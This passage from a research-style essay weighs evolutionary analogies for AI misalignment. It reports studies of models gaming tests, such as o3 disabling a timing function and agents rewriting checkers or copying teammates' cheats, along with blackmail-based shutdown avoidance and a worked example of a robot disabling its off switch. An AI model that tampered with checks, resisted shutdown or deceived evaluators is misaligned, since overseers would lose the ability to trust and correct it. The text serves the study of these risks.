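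Defenders of the analogy can also point out that a species adapted to a narrow niche may do badly elsewhere, much as a network that fits its training data too closely does badly on new data. Species lose traits they no longer use, and networks can lose old skills when they train on new ones. But researchers already knew these facts about networks, so matching them to biology afterwards is much weaker evidence than predicting them would have been.

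A single example can show that something is possible, even if it predicts nothing else. So the objection is compatible with the cautious version of the argument, that training may produce unintended goals. But it counts against using human history to estimate how often this will happen, or to conclude that we can learn almost nothing about an AI's goals from its training.

### Goal misgeneralisation

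Experiments on small game-playing networks soon provided examples that did not involve evolution. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied cases where a network keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

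The reward correctly described what the researchers wanted, so this was not a case of rewarding the wrong thing. Other games gave different proxies:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
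- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training, keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

The last result most closely resembles a sweet tooth. Keys were useful in training because they were scarce, and the agent kept gathering them when they no longer helped.

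Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them throughout the level. These results support the objection that designers can intervene, at least when they know which two features to separate.

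Success rates alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters and lava.

### Reward hacking

In goal misgeneralisation, a network learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, whereas in reward hacking the reward itself is flawed, as it was for the GRPO models that wrote nonsense of the right length. During training, a model that hacks its reward does what the reward favours. Reward hacking becomes an example of a proxy goal if the model keeps seeking high scores by illegitimate means once it is no longer rewarded for doing so.

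METR saw this in o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. On one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled the function that would have timed its work properly. METR's tests give models no reward, so METR interprets this behaviour as a habit that o3 learned in training.

How often o3 cheated depended greatly on the test. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from a set on AI research. The model could see the entire scoring program in the research tasks, which may have made ways to cheat easier to find. The model cheated even though it could recognize that doing so went against the user's wishes. When METR asked whether the plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten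 times. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

A habit can come from many parts of training. To examine the role of reinforcement learning, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using eight test settings. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty and the scoring program checked only the format. A model cheated if it made up a summary for the empty file.

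The later model cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across the pairs, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding tasks formed a large part of the models' reinforcement learning, so this suggests that training taught them to cheat. But some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to have the opportunity.

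Models trained on a flawed reward don't always learn to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models the Countdown number puzzle in two files, one containing the problem and the other a program to check the solution. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by altering either file. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at solving the puzzle.

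The researchers then fine-tuned the honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these were cheats that had passed the check. After further reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, hardly cheated at all. The 7-billion-parameter model cheated by rewriting the checking program to approve everything, whereas a model that had learned without examples changed the target number to one it could reach. So the same reward led to honest work or to either kind of cheating, depending on what the model had learned beforehand.

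The details of the task also matter. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, half of whom preferred harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited these users less in the role of a therapist (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more as a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). A general rule about whether optimisation produces proxies could not have predicted this reversal.

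### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on coding tests is usually a nuisance, but the problem would be much more serious if learning to cheat also made the model deceitful or hostile in other situations. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic demonstrated it in 2025 with models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks.

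Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, produced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors, and hints about how to cheat. The model could make the tests pass by ending the program before they ran, or by copying the expected answers into its code. The researchers then put the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law to gain more influence.

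The table shows four versions of the training. The misalignment score averages the results of these two tests and eight ratings from simulated conversations. The ranges cover separate training runs.

| Training | Cheats on the coding task? | Misalignment in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Tests repaired so that cheating fails | No | Low |
| Faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Faulty tests, with a prompt saying that cheating is acceptable | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
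| Documents presenting cheating as acceptable, then faulty tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the most direct evidence here that one behaviour can have several inner causes. Both groups learned to cheat on the same tasks, but only the group without the explanatory prompt became broadly misaligned. Training had apparently linked cheating to something different in each group, perhaps to disregard for the rules in the group without the prompt and to following instructions in the group with it.

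The last row makes it harder to rely on what a model says about itself. After reading about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as useful to developers, the model defended this view even when challenged. It still ended up more misaligned than models that hadn't read them. Some of that misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

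Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, examined a network's internal workings and found two learned solutions that caused bad behaviour. One caused it in general, and the other only on the narrow training task. Ordinary training produced the general solution, while learning the narrow one required an extra penalty in the loss. The general solution had a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances, which helps to explain why SGD tends to reach it.

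Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs. Commercial models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The paper *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and two other models cheated on more than half of a set of tasks where cheating required serious harm and evading oversight, while GPT-5.1 and four others cheated on fewer than a tenth. Some of the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

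### What evolution still adds

CoinRun is now a better existence proof of proxy goals than human history, because the agent was trained with gradients and researchers could move the coin to find out what it had learned. They could also retrain the agent with the coin moved in 2% of levels, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with contraception present in a small share of environments.

Human history is still relevant to Soares's point about technology, because humans created many of the conditions that separated their desires from their fitness. An agent that runs past a coin can't change its environment in this way, and none of these experiments tests whether a small error in an AI's goals would grow as it did in humans once the AI could transform its surroundings. We can't infer how likely this is for AI from the human example alone, especially since no designer was correcting humans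 along the way.

The analogy is also a poor guide to how misalignment spreads in language models. It suggests that a model will value things that were correlated with reward, as humans came to value sweetness. It gives no reason to think that a model that cheats on a programming test will also blackmail someone. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn a link between cheating and other bad behaviour from pre-training text. This would explain why a sentence in the prompt could prevent the spread by giving the cheating a different meaning, a remedy that has no counterpart in natural selection.

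## Would gradient descent produce selfish AI, as natural selection might?

The agent that runs past its coin in CoinRun has the wrong goal, but it isn't selfish. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects AI systems to compete with one another and the ones that spread furthest to be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of dangers from AI that draws on Hendrycks's paper, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs, because this reduces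 human control. Hendrycks also applies it to an AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed, even if the AI has no idea what a human is. With a definition this broad, some selfish AI is almost certain. The alarming part of the prediction covers only AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown.

### A population of products

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to whole AI agents, not to the parameters within an agent. Companies and armies will want different agents, so agents will vary. Developers build new versions from old ones, so traits carry over. Some agents will spread further than others.

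In one of his scenarios, some firms tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy it. Similarly, people are more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of a company's daily operations. AIs that break the law or are hard to switch off can therefore become more common even if nobody wants them to.

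Natural selection can also favour kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons would make AIs kind to people. Animals help their relatives, but AIs are not related to us. Animals also help partners who can help them in return, but people may have little to offer an AI that does everything better.

Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks counts this reuse as retention, so his argument doesn't require reproduction in the ordinary sense.

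Hendrycks lists training objectives among the ways to counteract evolution, since they reward good behaviour and punish bad, but he thinks they are flawed. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to score points by circling through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the course. Rewarding a model for answers that human judges believe can also teach it to tell them what they expect to hear. Both failures could happen with only one AI in the world. Hendrycks contrasts his account with older ones that blame unreliable training, so his account doesn't depend on SGD being natural selection.

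### What copying favours and what SGD favours

Suppose people copy one variant of an AI system 5% more often than the others, perhaps because it is awkward to uninstall. It starts as 1% of the population, so there is one of it for every 99 others. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. To reach half the population, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes

ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2

generations. The variant passes half in the 95th generation, and after another 95 it makes up 99% of the population. This calculation needs no information about whether the variant is useful to anyone.

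Suppose a single network has a parameter c that sets how strongly the network resists removal. The training data never involve removal, so the loss doesn't depend on c, and its gradient with respect to c is zero on every minibatch. If c starts at 0.01, it stays at 0.01 however long training runs, unless weight decay gradually shrinks it toward zero.

| Trait | Population with unequal copying | SGD |
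|---|---|---|
| People copy it 5% more often, and it has no effect on the loss | Rises from 1% to 51% in 95 generations | Gets no systematic push |
| It lowers the loss, and has no effect on copying | Stays at about 1% | Grows |
| People copy it 5% more often, and it raises the loss | Rises from 1% to 51% in 95 generations | Shrinks |

The case in the second row is unusual in practice, because people prefer to copy systems that do their job well. Hendrycks worries about the one in the third row.

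The table treats each trait as separate, but traits in real networks may not be. Suppose one parameter u controls how persistently an agent works, and the loss is (1 − u)². Suppose the same parameter also makes the agent work around interruptions, with a strength of u/2, in situations that never occur in training. Starting from u = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps of SGD raise u to 0.89 and the tendency to work around interruptions to 0.45. This tendency had no effect on the training loss and increased only because it shares a parameter with persistence, just as wide heads came with long legs in the earlier example of Lande's equation.

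Further training could remove this tendency only if the training includes interruptions, so that working around them raises the loss, and the network has a second parameter that can lower the tendency without lowering persistence. So SGD can produce a self-preserving network by accident, but it lacks the steady pressure in the table's first row, which would strengthen self-preservation merely because it helps a system to spread.

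### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development satisfies the minimal definition, which covers both a farmer breeding cattle and a drought killing plants. He then predicts selfishness, which they expect only from blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses the winners.

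One test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they escape and breed as they please. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this test they are only partly domesticated. Dogs satisfy all of Lewontin's conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks a human may be killed before it can breed. Other breeds are aggressive because their breeders wanted aggression. Domestication therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed an AI for lethality while keeping full control over which versions it copied.

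In their view AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Using Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian, they add two further differences from evolution in the wild:

- Variation is directed. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Genetic mutations are blind and mostly small.
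- Traits move sideways. A company can take an idea from a rival's product, so family trees become tangled. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection loses its grip as this happens.

Directed variation is a stronger reason for reassurance than sideways transfer. An engineer who foresees that a change will make an AI harder to control can leave the change out, so the variant never enters the population. Bacteria often transfer genes sideways, yet they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Among AI companies, sideways transfer could spread a profitable but harmful feature faster than separate lineages would.

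Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. In an appendix, he says that competition often determines what people select, so on one reading "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer that anyone may use the term this way, but can't then assume that predictions about natural selection in the wild apply to AI. Competitive markets don't always make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

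These examples refute the claim that competition must reward recklessness, but they don't show that it will reward safety in AI. Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons why the comparison may fail. A reactor has a limited number of well-understood ways to go wrong, while a general-purpose AI can do harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand aeroplanes far better than they do the inside of a neural network. Boudry and Friederich think these differences make AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why the differences would favour selfishness.

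### What breeders get without asking for it

For most of history, breeders did not know how heredity worked at the molecular level. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. No one had selected for the poison, and it did not help the potatoes spread. The parameter u in the example above is similar. Control over reproduction lets breeders discard such a potato once they discover the problem, but it doesn't prevent the problem from appearing.

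A different problem arises when people choose a harmful trait because they like it. Hendrycks observes that an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the pressure to please users makes domination by AI less of a worry, since AI that people select for usefulness should become submissive rather than selfish. But it warns that a flattering AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

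In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to biologists and AI researchers who had criticised the domestication argument, Boudry accepts that some buyers and sellers will favour engagement over welfare. He compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. The harm is real, but it comes from human motives such as profit, and calling the cigarette selfish does not explain it. He also thinks that having many users with different tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type, much as many dog owners produced many kinds of dog.

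That answers the claim that a market without central control is the same as blind selection. The answer is less convincing if nearly all the breeders share a weakness. For example, people who want different things from an AI may all prefer one that exaggerates its successes.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each design receives, and this amount is the design's fitness. Fitness needn't rise over time, since an AI might design worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Under these assumptions, good designs never disappear, and almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable design.

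Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of what a design gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the human evaluators. If the most capable reachable design receives 10 units of computing power for its abilities, and the most deceptive receives 2 for its deception, only a design that maximizes both can reach the highest possible total of 12. The population therefore becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can be, even though humans control reproduction throughout.

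The result depends on the model's assumptions that capability and deception vary independently, and that people never learn to recognise deception or change their rules in response. Boudry and Friederich think developers would respond. They argue that natural selection could produce deceptive AI only if deception built up over many generations without provoking an effective countermeasure, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

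Whether countermeasures work depends partly on how often they catch deceivers. For example, a variant that deceives the evaluators might leave 5% more copies, while the evaluators catch and delete some deceivers in each generation.

| Share of deceivers caught per generation | Growth relative to honest AIs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.05 | From 1% to half in 95 generations |
| 2% | × 1.029 | From 1% to half in 161 generations |
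| 10% | × 0.945 | Dies out |

The break-even point is reached when evaluators catch just under 5% of the deceivers in each generation. Domestication can therefore succeed with quite imperfect inspection, provided that deception brings only a small advantage. If deception earned 50% more copies, the evaluators would have to catch a third of the deceivers in each generation. Boudry points out that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. This is evidence of some countermeasures, but it provides little information about the deception that companies miss.

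Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but would gain nothing by fooling people. This remedy matters for SGD too, because a single network can learn to fool its judges without being copied. If human approval determines the reward and an impressive falsehood earns more approval than the truth, the gradient pushes the network towards the falsehood.

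### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would probably produce AIs that seek dominance and resist anyone who tries to switch them off. They cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which the military walls off a robot factory in a jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners get to build more robots like themselves.

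Even if AIs escaped human control, selection among them would not necessarily be blind. Intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, as engineers now plan AI systems. Boudry and Friederich infer that natural selection would then matter less. Their argument concerns the cause of the danger and offers little reassurance, because AIs could design themselves carefully but without regard for us.

Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents, although he expects someone to release them eventually. Trying to eradicate them would favour those hardest to find, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas a feral AI would need people only for as long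 as they maintained the computers and electricity supply it depended on.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that depend on humans. It assumes that disasters sometimes destroy AI systems and that humans can restore them. In this model, natural selection can favour AI behaviour that benefits humans, even if no AI reasons about human welfare.

Suppose a lineage of selfish AIs grows by 20% in an ordinary year and a lineage of helpful ones by 10%, and every tenth year a disaster destroys 90% of both. If people restore only the helpful AIs, to 90% of their pre-disaster numbers, the selfish lineage shrinks by about half over the decade while the helpful one doubles. If people can't tell the two apart and restore both, the selfish lineage grows more than fourfold and overtakes the helpful one. The same happens if the AIs learn to restore themselves.

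The paper finds corresponding conditions in its own model. AI lineages must depend sufficiently on human help, and people must direct that help accurately enough towards aligned AIs. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all. So selfishness towards humans isn't inevitable even among AIs that reproduce and compete, but avoiding it requires people to keep something the AIs need and to know which AIs are aligned.

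### Self-preservation as a means to an end

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, an AI might try to preserve itself even without any history of selection, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It succeeds on 95% of trips if nobody interferes, but on one trip in ten someone switches it off, so its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. If it first disables the switch, nobody can turn it off, but the lost time lowers its chance of success from 95% to 93%. That is still higher than 85.5%, so a robot that compares the two plans will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no ancestors that survived by doing this.

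The conclusion assumes that the robot chooses plans by their expected results, knows about the switch, can disable it, and has a goal that gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. The last assumption would fail if the designers gave an interrupted trip the same value as an uninterrupted one, 0.95. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 0.95 and disabling it 0.93, so the robot would leave it alone.

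Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the argument treats an AI's goals as if they were an animal's. An animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival, whereas a program has a narrow target in a particular context, and a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His favourite example is chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

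Chess programs are a poor test, however. A chess program considers only moves on the board, so it can't compare a plan that leaves the computer running with one that doesn't. Agents that carry out long tasks on real computers can learn that someone may stop them, and they sometimes have the means to interfere. The coffee example doesn't require a lasting drive, only a goal for one trip. Intelligence alone doesn't supply goals, as Boudry says, but developers give agents goals on purpose.

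Hendrycks relies on "fitness convergence" rather than instrumental convergence. He proposes that AIs that value anything besides their own spread lose out to those that don't. Under instrumental convergence, a robot that wants coffee would accept its own destruction if this guaranteed the coffee. An AI shaped by selection, by contrast, might sacrifice itself for its copies, as a worker bee dies defending the hive, or give up resources to create them. Hendrycks also doubts that an AI obsessed with a goal such as making paperclips would do well against competitors without such an obsession.

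### Self-preservation learned from human text

Language models might also learn self-preservation from their training text, most of which was written by people. In that text, people and fictional characters plead for their lives, lie to escape punishment, and fight back. If characters who face death in stories resist 90% of the time, a network trained to predict those stories has the lowest loss when it gives resistance a probability of 90%. In pre-training, SGD therefore favours self-preserving behaviour, at least in the text that the network produces for such characters.

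Natural selection affects AI indirectly, through human writing. Evolution gave people a drive to survive, people wrote about it, and the network learned to reproduce what they wrote. This complicates the comparison with domestication. Boudry says that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the wolf from the dog, and that cattle and pigs still struggle when people hurt them. A network with random parameters has no wild ancestor, but after it has trained on human text, developers who want an obedient assistant are like breeders in that they begin with something that can act out resistance, in this case human resistance.

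Boudry thinks most of the apparent deception and blackmail in current models comes from models continuing the stories they are given. A model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might do, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He calls this only the appearance of deception, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

The distinction matters more for explaining the behaviour than for preventing damage. A chatbot that imitates a character copying itself to another computer is writing fiction, but an agent that plays the same character with access to real computers may actually make the copy. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

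Imitation and instrumental reasoning may be hard to tell apart in a single test. In Jose and Stastny's blackmail test, for example, threatening someone fits a familiar plot and could also help the model avoid monitoring. Varying the test would help separate the two explanations. If a model resists shutdown when the scene resembles a thriller but not when the same facts appear in a dull log file, imitation is the better explanation. If it resists only when shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, instrumental reasoning is more likely. Changing the stories in the training data might reduce imitation, but it wouldn't remove the coffee robot's reason to avoid being shut down.

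### Genes that cheat, and models that influence their training

Some researchers suspect that a model could influence its own training to keep or strengthen traits its developers would want to remove. They call this gradient hacking, and sometimes compare it to genes that bias inheritance in their own favor.

In sexual reproduction, each variant of a gene in a parent normally has an even chance of entering any given egg or sperm. This keeps most genes cooperative, because a gene's future partners are unpredictable and it usually spreads only by helping whichever organism it is in. A few genes get better than even odds. For example, the t haplotype, a cluster of genes in mice, harms sperm that lack it, so more than half of the working sperm carry it.

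Such a gene can spread even when it harms the animal. Suppose ordinary parents have 100 offspring between them and pass an ordinary gene variant to 50 of them. Parents with one copy of the harmful variant have only 80 offspring but pass it to 90% of them, or 72. While the harmful variant is rare, it therefore spreads 1.44 times as fast as the ordinary one.

A cheating gene and a selfish circuit might each benefit by interfering with the process that is supposed to evaluate it. But the cheating gene relies on copying. Blind mutation can produce it, and it spreads without foresight because it is transmitted more often than its rivals. Under SGD, a circuit doesn't copy itself into the next version of the network at the expense of rival circuits, and the training program computes each parameter's gradient from outside the network. A circuit may persist because disturbing it would raise the loss,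 but useful circuits persist for the same reason, and persistence doesn't make a circuit spread.

A more plausible version involves the model as a whole. In reinforcement learning, the updates depend on what the model does, so a model that understood its situation might behave well during training to avoid changes to its goals. This would require foresight, which no gene has, and an existing goal to protect. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish. Their argument is a reason to doubt that deception explains where selfish goals come from. It leaves open whether a model that had acquired such a goal in some other way, from human text or as a side effect of training, could protect it from later correction.

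## Where do copying and competition already enter AI development?

A single run of SGD copies nothing, but many of the practices around it involve copying. Developers train several versions of a model and keep one, build new models from old ones, and run many agents side by side. These practices are better candidates for Darwinian selection than the training steps are.

### Choosing among trained versions

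Developers often train a model several times with different settings, test the results, and continue from a copy of the parameters of the version they like best. Their choices favor whatever the tests measure. This is selection in Lewontin's full sense, with the developers as breeders.

Openly available models leave a public record of their ancestry. On the website Hugging Face, anyone can download a model, fine-tune it and upload the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site. One IBM model had 146 descendants, including 18 children, only two of which had children of their own.

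Members of a family resembled one another, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. Random mutation wouldn't produce this pattern. If each child randomly changed 10 of its parent's 1,000 traits, it would differ from its parent in 10 traits and from a sibling in about 20. Siblings can be closer only if they tend to change in the same way, as when two developers both turn a multilingual model into an English-only one. Laufer and colleagues did find a strong trend towards English, along with trends towards permissive licences and shorter documentation. (They compared the models' descriptions, such as language and licence, rather than their parameters.)

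In the Price equation, consistent differences between parents and children belong in the transmission term. Selection for English would mean that English-only models had more children because they were English-only. The family trees show variation, inheritance and large differences in how many children models have, but a trend within families isn't by itself evidence of selection.

### Populations inside the training program

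*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017) introduced a method that automatically copies better networks during training. Many networks train by gradient descent at the same time, each with its own learning rate and other settings. From time to time, the program compares their scores. It replaces the parameters and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, then randomly alters the copied settings. Gradient descent then resumes.

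Suppose four networks score 70, 72, 75 and 80, and the worst becomes a copy of the best. The average rises from 74.25 to 76.75 before any further training. The whole rise belongs in the selection term of the Price equation, which is zero for a population of independent SGD runs.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, although the copy, unlike biological offspring, also receives everything the better network has learned. The researchers program the copying and choose the score that determines which networks are copied.

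This kind of selection can favor quick gains over better final results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, because smaller steps reduce the scatter from minibatch noise. Networks whose learning rate drops early can therefore win the next comparison and spread, even though the population would have ended up better with a later drop.

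Self-play, in which a network learns a game by playing against copies of itself, involves copying and competition but not necessarily selection. A copy that wins isn't copied more often. The program uses the result to compute a gradient for the network it is training, and the other copies serve only as opponents. However, success in self-play depends on the opponents, a feature of evolution that Sourbut had to exclude to derive the gradient. A network that learns to play rock against scissors will do badly once its opponents switch to paper. If the program also keeps a population of players and copies the winners more often, that part of the process is selection.

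### Inheritance through training data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, so a model can inherit from another without receiving any of its parameters. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) mentions documented cases in which models wrote over 98% of the data for a leading model's alignment training. The trained model inherits a way of responding, and whoever assembles the training data controls the copying.

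If the developer keeps every output, nothing is rewarded and the result is drift. Gilestro's simplest model treats a network's knowledge as a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. The next network sees n samples and adopts the frequencies it observes. An item that happens not to appear is lost. Diversity H, the chance that two random outputs contain different items, falls on average according to

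Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

where t is the number of generations. With 200 samples per generation, about 39% of the diversity disappears in 100 generations, without any selection against the lost items. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift.

Adding real data works like immigration into a population. If each generation also includes m real samples, and these are a small minority, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however much machine-written text there is. Preserving a particular rare item takes far more real samples, because an item that occurs once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000.

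Real networks don't follow the formula exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than it predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted. When trained only on its own output, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations, but it kept all thirty when about 10% of the training data was real.

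Selection begins when someone filters the outputs. If a developer trains the next model only on answers that pass a test, answers with traits that help them pass leave more descendants. The test may not reward what the developer wanted. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, the cheating answers that Khalifa and colleagues used to train other models had all passed the test.

Developers also merge models by averaging their parameters, which Gilestro compares to sexual reproduction. Merged language models sometimes outperformed all their parents, much as sex can bring together useful mutations that would otherwise compete. Boudry and Friederich expect mixing between lineages to weaken natural selection, but it can also help selection by combining good traits from different lineages.

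A 2025 study suggested that it could be difficult to know what one model will inherit from another. Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model then became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect known as subliminal learning.

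In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on, but not when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions.

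A trait that disappears when someone changes the instructions is unlikely to build up over many generations. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so it's unclear whether the same explanation applies.

### Habits that spread between working agents

Agents can also pick up habits from one another while they work, without any change to their parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

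Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table gives gpt-5.6-luna's results from several of the experiments.

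| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. Both seem to matter, since changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, but many still copied a rejected cheat. Agents also sometimes cheated before anyone had shown them how. Telling lone agents in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat.

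Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Part of that gap could reflect differences between problems or rounds, so the experiments that changed only the record give better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

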